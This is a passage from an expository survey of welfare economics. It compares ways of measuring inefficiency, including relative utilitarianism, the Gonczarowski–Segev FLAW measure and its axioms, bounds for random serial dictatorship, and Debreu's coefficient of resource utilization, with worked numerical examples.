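where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest utilities that person i gets from any option in X. Shifting or stretching someone's original utilities leaves their fraction unchanged, so the arbitrary zero and unit no longer matter. Anyone who is indifferent between all the options has a range of zero and drops out of the sum.

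| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Rescaled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

B ranks first. A person's rescaled utility for an option, like Ruth's 4 out of 10 for the city, is the chance of getting their best option, and otherwise their worst, that they find exactly as good as having that option for certain. According to *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2021), Arrow credited this idea to Abraham Kaplan in 1951, and it is almost implicit in the usual proof that vNM utilities exist.

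### Why everyone gets the same range

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if society and each person in it rank lotteries by expected utility, and society also satisfies a Pareto condition, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities. Roughly, Pareto indifference makes social utility depend only on individual utilities. The dependence has to be linear because the utility of a coin toss between two options is the average of their utilities, both for society and for each person.

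The theorem does not determine the weights. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that a planner could give very little weight to people whose tastes the planner considers bad, or extra weight to people with unusual preferences, and still meet Harsanyi's conditions. Relative utilitarianism gives everyone's rescaled utility the same weight, and economists have justified this in several ways.

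*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) weakens Arrow's axioms, chiefly by letting the social ranking respond to strength of preference. Its abstract opens with a quotation that gives the reason already seen with Ruth's utilities, which is that only comparisons with other options show how strongly someone prefers x to y.

In place of Arrow's independence, they use a condition on redundant options, and they define "redundant" more broadly than Nebel does. An option is redundant if everyone finds it exactly as good as the same lottery over the remaining options. Suppose both people find a fourth option, E, as good as a coin toss between A and C, so its utilities are (5, 5). If both later find E as good as a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C, its utilities become (3, 7), but the social ranking of A, B and C must not change. Relative utilitarianism meets this condition because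 no lottery is better than a person's best option or worse than their worst, so a redundant option never changes anyone's scale.

Though the condition looks weak, Börgers and Choo use a version of it to derive equal weights for everyone. They also require that the relative weight of two people depend only on those two people's preferences. If there are many options, one can change a person's utilities for some of them while those are redundant, then make the others redundant and change those too. The person's weight stays the same at each step, so it can't depend on their preferences. Anonymity then makes all the weights equal. The argument needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, which Börgers and Choo think reasonable for something like income tax codes.

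Dhillon and Mertens use a weak monotonicity condition and continuity instead of the requirement on relative weights. They claim that monotonicity makes each person's weight depend only on that person's own preferences. Börgers and Choo show that this is wrong, using an example from Dhillon and Mertens's paper in which a person's weight depends on how many others share the same preferences. The theorem still holds because continuity excludes such cases.

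Edi Karni's 1998 argument is based on impartiality. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, explain that Karni lets different people face different lotteries and assumes that people are equally well off when they have the same chance of getting their best option rather than their worst. Suppose one allocation puts Ruth at 0.8 on this scale and Tom at 0.3, another puts Ruth at 0.3 and Tom at 0.8, and everybody else is indifferent. An impartial observer has no reason to favour either allocation, so they tie, which requires equal weights.

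Karni and Weymark reach the same result without giving people separate lotteries, by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. Under this axiom, society is indifferent between two lotteries if everyone except two people is indifferent and those two people's rescaled utilities differ by the same amount in opposite directions. In the example, going from C to A takes person 1 from 0 to 1 and person 2 from 1 to 0, so society is indifferent between A and C, and the two weights must be equal. To apply this to every pair of people in a larger group, Karni and Weymark assume that each person prefers one lottery to another in some pair where everyone else is indifferent.

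Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, considers how to divide a bundle of resources. Each person's utility from receiving nothing is set to zero, and the key axiom is that giving the whole bundle to one person is equally bad whoever that person is. Each person's weight is then 1 divided by the utility they would get from the whole bundle. Segal varies the bundle while keeping preferences fixed, unlike Dhillon and Mertens, who vary preferences over a fixed set of options.

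Suppose Ann's utility is the number of loaves she gets and Bob's is the square root of his number. If there are 4 loaves, Ann's utility from getting all of them would be 4 and Bob's would be 2, so we divide their utilities by 4 and 2. If there are 16, we divide by 16 and 4.

| Division | Sum with 4 loaves available | Sum with 16 loaves available |
|---|---|---|
| Ann 3, Bob 1 | 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 | 0.19 + 0.25 = 0.44 |
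| Ann 2, Bob 2 | 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21 | 0.13 + 0.35 = 0.48 |

As with Pazner's ray, a bigger harvest reverses the order of the two divisions.

All these arguments assume that moving from worst to best counts the same for everyone. Luce and Raiffa objected that when a rich and a poor person gamble for a dollar, the rescaling treats the dollar as equally important to both. Defenders such as Segal reply that they propose the equality as a matter of fairness, not as a fact about satisfaction. Karni and Weymark say the same, and quote Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". This defence is reasonable when the options cover most of what matters in people's lives, but weak when the list is short and one person has much more at stake than another, as with the dollar.

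### A dominated option changes the winner

If we add an option D with utilities (−30, 0) to the first example, A dominates D, because person 1 prefers A and person 2 is indifferent. But person 1's utilities now range from −30 to 10 instead of from 0 to 10.

| Option | Original utilities | Person 1 rescaled | Person 2 rescaled | Sum without D | Sum with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 40/40 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
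| B | (6, 6) | 36/40 = 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| C | (0, 10) | 30/40 = 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| D | (−30, 0) | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

C now ranks above B because the gap between them has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.15 for person 1, who prefers B, but is still 0.4 for person 2, who prefers C. Anyone who wants C therefore has a reason to propose an option that would be terrible for person 1, even though nobody would choose it.

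Relative utilitarianism thus violates stability under removal. It also violates Arrow's independence, as Sen's result on non-comparable utilities implies. If D stays on the list but person 1 comes to consider it no worse than C, B returns to first place, although nobody has changed their mind about B or C.

Arrow saw the problem in 1951 and called this way of adding utilities "extremely unsatisfactory" (quoted by Gonczarowski and Segev). Karni and Weymark concede that such a reversal is arguably an unsatisfactory feature of the method, and compare it with the Borda count. Third options can be useful evidence about strength of preference, as Pearce argued, but D is poor evidence here. It is dreadful for person 1, and the list contains nothing comparable for person 2, but we learn little from this about how much person 1 would lose if society chose C instead of B. If we also add an option with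 utilities (0, −30), both people's ranges become 40, and B wins again with 1.8, against 1.75 each for A and C.

### The universal set

Dhillon and Mertens respond by fixing the scale in advance. They assume that the option set includes "each person's best and worst alternative within the 'universal' set", besides the options actually under discussion. Adding or deleting other options then leaves each person's utility range unchanged, so the ranking of the remaining options stays the same. Their method still violates Arrow's independence, because the ranking depends on people's opinions of their best and worst options.

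This moves the difficulty to choosing the universal set. If the set includes D, C is the best choice even when only A, B and C are available, and if it doesn't, B is. With person 2's scale fixed, B ranks above C if the worst utility the set allows person 1 is above −5, and below C if it is under −5. At −4 the sums are 1.31 for B and 1.29 for C, and at −6 they are 1.35 and 1.375. An analyst who decides whether some bad outcome is possible enough to include therefore also decides how much person 1's interests count.

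Including every imaginable outcome doesn't solve the problem either. In an axiom system for a different welfare function, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura assumed a state that is worst for everyone, such as the death of all members of society. Suppose the universal set contains this state, with utilities of −990 for person 1 and −90 for person 2. The difference between A and C is now 1% of person 1's range and 10% of person 2's, so person 2 has ten times as much influence on that choice. The people who most dread a catastrophe, relative to their ordinary concerns, would have the least influence on everyday decisions.

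The people affected by a decision shouldn't choose the set while they are arguing for particular options, since each side would gain from adding outcomes that are terrible for the other. As with the list for a Borda count, it is safer to settle and publish the set in advance. If the set changes later, perhaps because a new technology creates better or worse outcomes, even the rankings of old options may reverse. A statistical office would then have to recalculate its earlier reports on the new scale before comparing them with the latest one. Publishing the point at which the recommendation changes, such as −5 in the example, also lets readers judge how much depends on the choice of set.

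Some problems have no natural universal set. If the options are distributions of income and there is no upper limit on income, people who always want more have no best option. Fleurbaey and Zuber propose taking the scale from a poverty line instead. They choose units so that a small amount of extra consumption at the line adds the same utility for everyone. If nobody is risk-seeking, a little extra consumption then counts at least as much for someone below the line as for anyone above it.

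The method makes the comparison of Ann and Bob independent of the harvest. With a poverty line of one loaf, we double Bob's utilities, and the division that gives Ann 3 and Bob 1 has the higher total utility, 5 against 4.83. With a line of four loaves, we multiply Bob's utilities by 4, and the equal division has the higher total, 7.66 against 7. The choice of poverty line therefore affects the ranking as much as the choice of universal set did, though a government may find a poverty line easier to justify than a list of everyone's worst possible outcomes.

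### The order does not fix a number

Accepting relative utilitarianism and the option set doesn't determine how inefficient each option is. Gonczarowski and Segev list several formulas that give the relative utilitarian order. The table applies them to the options, with n = 2 people and |X| = 4 options.

| Inefficiency of x | A | B | C | D | A's score divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n − U(x) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
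| (n − U(x)) / \|X\| | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 2 |
| n − U(x) + \|X\| | 5 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 6 | 1.11 |
| nⁿ − U(x)ⁿ | 3 | 1.75 | 0.94 | 4 | 1.71 |
| (max U − U(x)) / n | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.875 | 3 |

Every formula ranks C first, then B, A and D. But depending on the formula, A is from 1.11 to 3 times as inefficient as B. The axiom systems of Karni, Segal, and Dhillon and Mertens can't help choose between the formulas, because they determine only the order.

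The formulas can also disagree when we compare different problems. By n − U(x), choosing A when D is available scores 1, which is worse than the 0.8 for choosing B when D is unavailable. If we divide by the number of options, the scores become 0.25 and 0.27, so choosing B looks worse.

Further requirements narrow the field. If the score of a lottery must equal the average score of its outcomes, nⁿ − U(x)ⁿ drops out, because a coin toss between A and C scores 2.11 and the average of their scores is 1.97. If the best option must score zero, only the last formula in the table is left. Gonczarowski and Segev note that it is the only one, up to a choice of unit, that meets a variant of their own axioms in which each person's best and worst options are the fixed reference points. (Their own measure, FLAW, rescales over the Pareto frontier, so D would not affect it.)

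A complete social ranking of lotteries doesn't determine the inefficiency numbers either. If B's utilities in the example with A, B and C fall from (6, 6) to (5.1, 5.1), the sums change from 1, 1.2 and 1 to 1, 1.02 and 1. The new sums are a shifted and shrunk version of the old ones, so society ranks all lotteries over the three options exactly as before. But by the last formula, the inefficiency of A falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Börgers and Choo observe that the ranking can change abruptly. B stays strictly ahead until its utilities reach (5, 5), when society becomes indifferent between all lotteries, whereas the inefficiency of A shrinks gradually to zero.

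## Measuring inefficiency against the Pareto frontier

Relative utilitarianism has two weaknesses as an inefficiency measure. A dominated option such as D can change which option wins, and many formulas give the same order but different numbers. Gonczarowski and Segev published a measure in December 2024, last revised in August 2026, that removes the first weakness and leaves only the unit of measurement open in the second. They call it the *Frontier-normalized Loss in Average Welfare*, or FLAW. It rescales each person's utility by its range over the Pareto frontier instead of over all the options:

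V(x) = (1/n) Σ (uᵢ(x) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

FLAW(x) = (highest V of any option) − V(x)

Here minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest utilities that person i gets anywhere on the frontier. Finding them requires checking only the undominated options, because a lottery on the frontier never gives positive probability to a dominated one.

In the example with A, B and C, all three options are undominated, so both people's utilities run from 0 to 10 on the frontier. Adding D doesn't change these ranges, because A dominates D.

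| Option | Utilities | Rescaled | V | FLAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | (6, 6) | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | (0, 10) | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | (−30, 0) | −3 and 0 | −1.5 | 2.1 |

A, B and C have the same scores whether or not D is on the list. Options on the frontier always score less than 1. D scores more than 1 because it leaves person 1 much worse off than any option on the frontier would.

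An analyst who uses FLAW therefore doesn't have to decide which terrible outcomes belong in a universal set. Adding an outcome in which everyone dies, with utilities of −990 and −90, doesn't change the other scores, and that outcome gets a score of 54.6.

### The six axioms

A *problem* consists of a finite set of options and a group of people with vNM preferences over them. An inefficiency measure assigns a nonnegative number to every option and lottery in every problem. Gonczarowski and Segev require it to satisfy six conditions.

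- *Pareto monotonicity*: strong Pareto and Pareto indifference both hold, with a lower score counting as better.
- *Anonymity*: if people exchange preferences, all scores stay the same.
- *Expected inefficiency*: the score of a lottery is the average score of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- *Independence*: if removing some options leaves the ideal point and the point of minimal expectations unchanged, the difference between the scores of any two remaining options stays the same.
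- *Population-size stability*: if identical copies of a problem exist side by side, each with its own people, then moving from x to y in all the copies changes the score by as much as it does in one.
- *Feasibility*: in every problem, some option or lottery scores zero.

The independence axiom covers fewer removals than ordinary stability under removal, but it is stronger where it applies, because it preserves the size of each difference as well as the order. Suppose deleting an option reduced the gap between A and B from 0.1 to 0.01. B would still be ahead, so ordinary stability would allow the change, but the original 0.1 would then be meaningless.

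### Why FLAW is the only measure that meets them

Gonczarowski and Segev prove that a measure meets all six axioms if and only if it equals FLAW multiplied by a positive constant that is the same for every problem. The only remaining choice is the unit, such as whether to report 0.1 or 10%.

Three of the axioms imply that dominated options do not matter, and the proof relies on this. We delete D from the problem with A, B, C and D.

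1. Deleting D leaves the frontier unchanged, and with it both reference points. By independence, the scores of A, B and C can only all rise or all fall by the same amount.
2. In the smaller problem, the lowest score is zero (feasibility).
3. In the larger problem, some option or lottery also scores zero. If it uses D, we can replace D by A, which can't raise the score (Pareto monotonicity). So a zero score is available without D here too.
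4. The lowest score among the remaining options is therefore zero in both problems, and none of their scores can have changed.

The same argument covers exact duplicates, so FLAW passes the duplicate test that the recalculated Borda count failed.

The rest of the proof determines how much weight each person's utility gets.

Pareto monotonicity includes Pareto indifference, so the score depends only on people's utilities. Expected inefficiency makes this dependence linear, much as in Harsanyi's theorem. Pareto monotonicity also allows us to give everyone a positive weight, and feasibility sets the best option's score to zero. An option's score is therefore how far its weighted sum of utilities falls short of the highest possible sum. So far, the weights could still differ from problem to problem.

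A standard problem has n + 1 outcomes, in which either one of n people wins or nobody does. Each person gets 1 from winning and 0 otherwise. We can add these outcomes to any real problem with n people by making a win exactly as good for each person as their best real option, and anything else exactly as good as their worst option on the frontier. For A, B and C, the added outcomes have utilities (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0). For each added outcome, some real option is at least as good for everyone, so the real options keep their scores.

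Deleting the real options from the combined problem leaves only the contest and does not change the two reference points. By independence, the difference in score between "nobody wins" and "person 1 wins" is the same in the contest as in the combined problem. This difference is the weight of person 1's rescaled utility. Each person's weight is therefore the same in every problem with n people, because every such problem can be linked to the same contest.

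By anonymity, everyone in the contest has the same weight. We can write this weight as cₙ/n, where cₙ might depend on the number of people, n.

**Different numbers of people.** In a contest between three people, going from "person 1 wins" to "nobody wins" is a loss of c₃/3. In two copies of that contest, the same change takes the win from two of six people, a loss of 2c₆/6 = c₆/3. By population-size stability the two losses are equal, so c₃ = c₆. Three copies of a two-person contest give c₂ = c₆ in the same way, so c₃ = c₂. The same argument works for any number of people, so the constant does not depend on population size.

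None of the axioms is redundant. For example, multiplying FLAW by the product of the distinct prime factors of the number of options breaks only independence. A then scores 0.3 when there are three options, but 0.2 when D makes four, because the only prime factor of 4 is 2. Multiplying by the number of options itself would also break population-size stability, because copying a problem changes that number but adds no new prime factors. Adding 1 to every score breaks only feasibility. Both measures rank the options exactly as FLAW does.

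### Frontier or full range

This result depends largely on the choice of reference points. If the independence axiom holds each person's worst option fixed, instead of their lowest point on the frontier, the same proof yields the average loss under relative utilitarianism. Deleting D then moves a reference point, so the axiom no longer requires the other scores to stay the same. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't determine which range to use.

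Gonczarowski and Segev argue for using the frontier on the grounds that a loss should depend only on the option being evaluated and the options that might be best. If people's utilities were comparable, we would know which option had the highest total and could ignore the rest. But they are not comparable, and each option on the frontier has the highest total in some choice of units, so any of them might be the best. D cannot be the best, because no choice of units gives it the highest total.

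This is a strong reason to keep D out of the comparison between B and C. But the frontier still depends on the option set. Suppose we add an option E with utilities (−10, 11). E is very bad for person 1, but no option dominates it, because it is the best option for person 2. Person 1's frontier range now runs from −10 to 10, and person 2's from 0 to 11.

| Option | Utilities | Rescaled | V | FLAW |
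|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| B | (6, 6) | 0.8 and 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| C | (0, 10) | 0.5 and 0.91 | 0.70 | 0 |
| E | (−10, 11) | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

C now beats B, although nobody has changed their mind about either and E does not win. The independence axiom allows this because E moves both reference points. If D is also on the list, D's score falls from 2.1 to 1.2. FLAW violates stability under removal in general. It also violates Arrow's independence, because people's opinions of E affect the ranking of B and C.

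The change is also abrupt. If E's utilities were (−10, 10), C would dominate it, and B would be the best option with C at 0.1. If E gave person 2 a utility of 10.01 instead, C would be the best option and B would score 0.05. Survey utilities are never accurate to a tenth of a per cent, so an analyst should check whether any option that sets the minimum or maximum of someone's utility range is only just undominated. If E gives person 2 a utility of 11, it reverses the order of B and C only if it gives person 1 less than −6.5.

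Manipulating FLAW is harder than manipulating relative utilitarianism. With two people, proposing something awful for person 1 works only if the proposal also gives person 2 more than any other option does. This safeguard is weaker in a larger group, because an option that is even slightly better than all the others for one person is undominated, however bad it is for everyone else.

### Whether everyone's range should count the same

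FLAW treats the distance between the ends of the frontier as equally important for everyone. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, discuss an example of Pearce's that shows how bad the results can be. Under option x, four children each get 1,001 toys and a fifth child dies of a painful illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Suppose each child has a utility of 1 for living with 1,001 toys, 0.999 for living with 1,000 and 0 for dying.

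If x and y are the only options, both are on the frontier. The whole range for each of the first four children is then one toy, which counts as much as the fifth child's life. V is 0.8 for x and 0.2 for y, so FLAW is 0 for x and 0.6 for y.

Peitler and Schlag add four options, in each of which one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. These options are undominated, since the survivors have one more toy than under y. Every child's range now runs from death to 1,001 toys, so y scores 0 and x about 0.2. But if the survivors got only 1,000 toys in the added options, y would dominate all four. FLAW would then exclude them and rank x above y again, so the harm of death to the first four children affects the comparison only if someone else would gain a toy from it.

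Peitler and Schlag prefer to let dominated options count. They call an option *comparable* if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the remaining options, and they require only that comparable options make no difference. D is not comparable, because nothing else on the list is as bad for person 1. From this idea they derive two versions of relative utilitarianism. The first sets each person's scale using the available options, and the second uses every option possible in the setting, available or not. If x and y are the only available options, the first version lets the child die, as FLAW does, and the second does not. But the second version brings back the problem of deciding what counts as possible.

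Other writers object to giving everyone's utilities the same range. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that the only way to compare how well different people's preferences are satisfied is to rescale everyone's utilities from 0 to 1, that this is unfair, and that well-being therefore can't consist in satisfying preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, disputes that rescaling is the only way, but this doesn't make it any fairer.

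*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proposes rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance, on the grounds that this gives people an equal say. Variance uses all of a person's utilities, not just the two extremes, but it is sensitive to dominated options. Adding D to A, B and C nearly quadruples the spread of person 1's utilities and hardly changes person 2's, so C beats B by 2.36 to 1.80 after dividing by the standard deviation. Unlike FLAW, this method also depends on how many near-copies of an option are on the list.

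More generally, Caradonna and Raines (2026) show in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* that, for preferences over lotteries, Harsanyi's sums, relative utilitarianism and the Nash welfare function, which multiplies people's gains, all amount to adding up utilities in some common unit. They treat people's utilities as comparable if such a unit exists. It could be an amount of some good, possibly an abstract one, that adds the same number to everyone's utility whatever they already have. The methods differ only in the unit, which has to be chosen on economic or moral grounds.

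FLAW's unit is reasonable when people are choosing between flats of similar quality or dates for a meeting, but not when one person has a toy at stake across their range and another has their survival at stake. Analysts can let readers judge whether the unit is reasonable by publishing the outcomes at each end of each person's range.

### Indifference to how losses are distributed

Expected inefficiency is the other axiom most open to dispute. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that averaging over lotteries disregards fairness. A coin toss between A and C has a FLAW of 0.1, the same as choosing A outright, although the coin toss gives both people a chance.

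Gonczarowski and Segev give an example of a measure that meets the other five axioms but not this one. It squares each person's rescaled loss from their best option, averages the squares, and subtracts the lowest average available. A and C score 0.34 each, B scores 0, and the coin toss scores only 0.09. Squaring gives a large loss for one person more weight than small losses for several people that add up to the same total.

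FLAW also lacks this feature when outcomes are certain. The average loss is 0.01 whether one person in a hundred loses their whole range or all hundred lose one hundredth of theirs. Gonczarowski and Segev think this is desirable because they want to measure the size of the overall loss, not who bears it. That is a defensible aim for a measure of inefficiency, but a low FLAW is therefore no evidence of fairness. Reporting the largest individual loss alongside the average would reveal the most worrying cases.

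The axiom also makes scores depend on people's attitudes to risk. If person 1 became more cautious, so that B's utility rose from 6 to 8 on the same scale, A's FLAW would double from 0.1 to 0.2, even if person 1 enjoyed A and B as much as before. Gonczarowski and Segev cite Dhillon and Mertens, who argue that this dependence matters less for measuring policies than for voting.

### Comparing scores between problems

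Within one problem, the ratio between two scores has a concrete meaning. D's score of 2.1 is 21 times A's score of 0.1, which means that FLAW ranks A for certain equally with a lottery that yields D with probability 1/21 and B otherwise. To compare scores from two problems, Gonczarowski and Segev merge the two sets of options into one problem with the same reference points. If merging would change those points, they link the two problems through a third.

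This makes comparisons between problems consistent, but not always informative. Suppose two friends can go to an Italian restaurant, go to a French one or stay at home. One has utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for these options and the other has 9, 10 and 0. The frontier runs between the two restaurants, so each friend's utility varies by only 1 along it, and staying at home has a FLAW of 9.5. If each friend's utility for their second choice rises from 9 to 9.9, the FLAW of staying at home rises roughly tenfold, to 99.5, although the only change is that the friends disagree less about where to eat.

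If they like both restaurants equally, their ranges are zero and the formula breaks down. Gonczarowski and Segev exclude problems in which someone is indifferent along the entire frontier, arguing that this person plays no real part in the conflict. An earlier version of their paper covered such cases. Because of this exclusion, FLAW can't measure waste when everybody agrees on the best outcome. More generally, high scores for dominated options are a poor basis for comparing problems. Scores for outcomes on the frontier are safer because they always lie between 0 and 1.

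### Random serial dictatorship

Housing offices and schools often allocate places without money. One common method is *random serial dictatorship*, which puts people in random order and lets each in turn take their favourite remaining place. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. No other assignment dominates the final one, but the lottery over assignments may be dominated by another lottery. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) explains that this can happen because a mixture of two undominated lotteries need not be undominated.

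For example, three people want three flats and rank them in the same order.

| | Flat a | Flat b | Flat c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Random serial dictatorship gives each person a one-third chance of each flat, so their expected utilities are 3.67, 3.67 and 6.33. If person 3 takes flat b and the other two toss a coin for flat a, everyone is better off, with expected utilities of 5, 5 and 9. Random serial dictatorship has a FLAW of about 0.18 here, and the coin toss has a FLAW of 0.

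Gonczarowski and Segev prove that the method's FLAW is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, in any problem with equal numbers of people and objects where nobody is indifferent between two objects.

They also prove a limit for every method that uses only people's rankings. Suppose n people all rank the flats in the same order, but person 1 cares only about getting the best flat, person 2 about getting one of the best two, and so on. Such a method can't distinguish these people. If it treats them alike, everyone is equally likely to get each flat, and the average rescaled utility is about one half. Giving the best flat to person 1, the second best to person 2 and so on would satisfy everyone except the last person. That person hardly minds which flat they get, but FLAW stretches their slight preferences to a full range. The loss is therefore at least 1/2 − 1/n, which is 0.4 for ten people and 0.49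 for a hundred. Favouring some people over others doesn't help, because the loss is then at least as large for some rearrangement of the people in the same profile.

Therefore, no mechanism that uses only rankings can have a worst-case inefficiency below 0.5. The worst case for random serial dictatorship is at most 0.69, so no such mechanism can reduce it by more than about 28%. This limit applies whether or not the mechanism is truthful, but it is most useful for comparing truthful mechanisms, because people may misreport their rankings under other mechanisms.

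The proof of the ln 2 bound adapts one from *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang, 2014) and has three steps.

1. Rescaling utilities over all the objects, instead of over the frontier, can only make the worst case worse. A bound for the simpler scale therefore also holds for FLAW.
2. In the worst cases, each person's rescaled utilities are all close to 0 or 1. If some lie in between, shifting them all up or down together changes the loss along a straight line, so one of the two directions makes the loss at least as large.
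3. Let k be the number of people who get an object worth nearly 1 to them in the best assignment. Each turn can spoil this for at most two of them, namely the person who chooses and the person whose object they take. After l turns, at least k − 2l of them are still waiting with their object free, among n − l people in all. The next person to choose is one of these with a probability of at least (k − 2l)/(n − l). Adding up these probabilities gives a minimum total for the method. The gap between k and this total is largest when k = n, where it is at most n ln 2. Dividing by n gives ln 2.

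A loss of 0.69 of each person's range would be very large, so the bound does not show that random serial dictatorship is nearly efficient. The comparison with other methods is more informative, but it leaves out those that ask people how strongly they prefer one object to another. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found a truthful method of that kind for three people and three objects that does better than any method based on rankings. Gonczarowski and Segev leave the exact worst case of random serial dictatorship as an open problem.

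Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues measured a method's total utility as a fraction of the highest possible total, with everyone's utilities on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. The worst-case ratio for random serial dictatorship falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of people, n, grows, and no truthful method's ratio falls more slowly. The two results are compatible because the ratio can be low even when the loss per person is small. With 10,000 people, the ratio can fall to the order of 1/100 when the best assignment satisfies only about 100 of them, so the loss per person is at most about 0.01. Ratios are more sensitive to such cases, but they need a meaningful zero, which vNM utilities don't have.

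Another measure is the factor by which everyone's expected utility could rise at once. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Approximate Efficiency in Matching Markets*, call a lottery γ-approximately efficient if no other lottery multiplies everyone's expected utility by γ. In the example with three flats, the coin toss multiplies the utilities of persons 1 and 2 by 1.36 and person 3's by 1.42, so everyone could gain by a factor of at least 1.36.

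Garg, Tao and Végh (2025), in *Tight Efficiency Bounds for the Probabilistic Serial and Related Mechanisms*, apply this measure to a method in which everyone "eats" their favourite remaining object at the same speed, and the share of an object that a person eats becomes their probability of receiving it. They prove that the factor γ never has to exceed ln n + 1 for n people, or about 7.9 for a thousand. The measure avoids comparing different people's utilities, but it needs a meaningful zero for each person, and it counts every lottery on the frontier as perfect, however one-sided it is.

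### Computing FLAW for an assignment

For a short list of options, an analyst can check each one against lotteries over the others, keep the undominated ones and find each person's range. This is impractical for assigning objects to people, since ten people and ten objects allow 3,628,800 assignments. Gonczarowski and Segev give a faster method.

The top of each person's range is their favourite object, because they would get it if they chose first. The bottom is the least preferred object that they receive in any undominated assignment. This is harder to find, because no fast general method is known for deciding whether a given person receives a given object in some undominated assignment. But the range requires only the worst such object, which can be found as follows.

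1. Start with the object that the person likes least.
2. Check whether everyone else could have an object that they strictly prefer to this one. Standard matching algorithms do this quickly.
3. If they could, this object is the bottom of the person's range. If not, move to the next object up and repeat.

The check works because, if all the others can have something better, there is an undominated assignment in which they do, and the object is left for the remaining person. Conversely, suppose that o is the worst object Ann receives in any undominated assignment, and that Bob has something he likes less than o in an assignment where she receives it. Swapping their objects would help Bob, so it must hurt Ann, because the original assignment is undominated. Any undominated assignment that improves on the swap must still leave Ann with something worse than o, because otherwise it would dominate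 the original. This contradicts the assumption that o is the worst object she receives.

Suppose Ann and Bob rank three objects a, b, c, and Cleo ranks them c, a, b. For Ann, the method starts with her worst object, c. She could receive c only if Bob and Cleo both preferred a and b to c, and Cleo does not. The method then checks b. Bob can have a and Cleo can have c, and each prefers that to b, so b is the bottom of Ann's range. How much Ann dislikes c therefore does not affect any score. The same check shows that Cleo receives c in every undominated assignment, so she is indifferent along the whole frontier, and we remove both her and c from the problem.

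Once everyone's range is known, a standard algorithm for the assignment problem can find the highest average rescaled utility. The FLAW of the actual assignment is that maximum minus the assignment's own average. For Ann and Bob, either way of dividing a and b gives an average of 0.5, so each division has a FLAW of 0.

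## Measuring waste in resources, costs and money

Analysts rarely have the vNM utilities that FLAW needs. They more often know what goods people have, how long journeys take, or how much money people would gain or lose from a policy. Debreu's coefficient, the price of anarchy and the compensation tests use this kind of information. All three compare an outcome with a benchmark and can favour an outcome that everyone likes less.

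### Debreu's coefficient

In *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization*, Gérard Debreu (1951) introduced a measure of what an economy loses by falling short of the Pareto frontier. The coefficient is the smallest share of the available resources that could keep everyone as well off as they are, so a coefficient of 1 means no waste. If z lists the amounts of each good available, the coefficient is the smallest number ρ such that dividing up ρz could give everyone a bundle they find at least as good as their current one. In an economy with production, ρz must also cover the inputs.

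Suppose two people each have a utility equal to the square root of the product of their apples and oranges. One has 8 apples and 2 oranges, and the other has 2 apples and 8 oranges, so each has a utility of 4. Each would also have a utility of 4 with 4 of each fruit, which would take 8 of the 10 apples and 8 of the 10 oranges. No smaller share of the available fruit would give both people a utility of 4, so the coefficient is 0.8.

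Debreu valued the loss at the prices that would prevail in the economy without waste. Here, people with equal amounts of both fruits would swap them one for one, so the prices are equal, and the 16 pieces of fruit they need are worth 80% of the 20 available. These prices are not always unique. In *Debreu's Coefficient of Resource Utilization, the Solow Residual, and TFP*, ten Raa (2003) gives the example of a person who uses two goods only in equal amounts and has one unit of each, when one unit of the first good and two of the second are available. Depending on the prices, the value of what the person has, divided by the value of what is available, can be anything from 0.5 to 1. The smallest share of the available goods that keeps the person as well off is 1, because any smaller share would contain less than one unit of the first good. The better answer is 1, since nobody could use the spare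 unit of the second good.

If the available resources stay the same, the coefficient satisfies weak Pareto, because keeping everyone at a higher level of welfare takes a larger share of them. It can violate strong Pareto if people don't want every good. Suppose Ann eats only apples, Bob eats only oranges, and there are 10 of each. If Ann gets 8 apples and Bob gets 4 oranges, the coefficient is 0.8. If Bob gets 7 oranges instead, it is still 0.8, because Ann still needs 8 of the 10 apples.

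The conflict with Pareto is more serious when resources change. Suppose one of the first two people now has 18 apples and 2 oranges, and the other has 2 apples and 18 oranges. Each has a utility of 6, so both are better off than before. But 12 of each fruit would be enough to give them both that utility, and there are now 20 of each, so the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

The coefficient also violates Arrow's independence. Compare two ways of dividing 10 apples and 10 oranges, the second of which leaves half of one apple and half of one orange unused:

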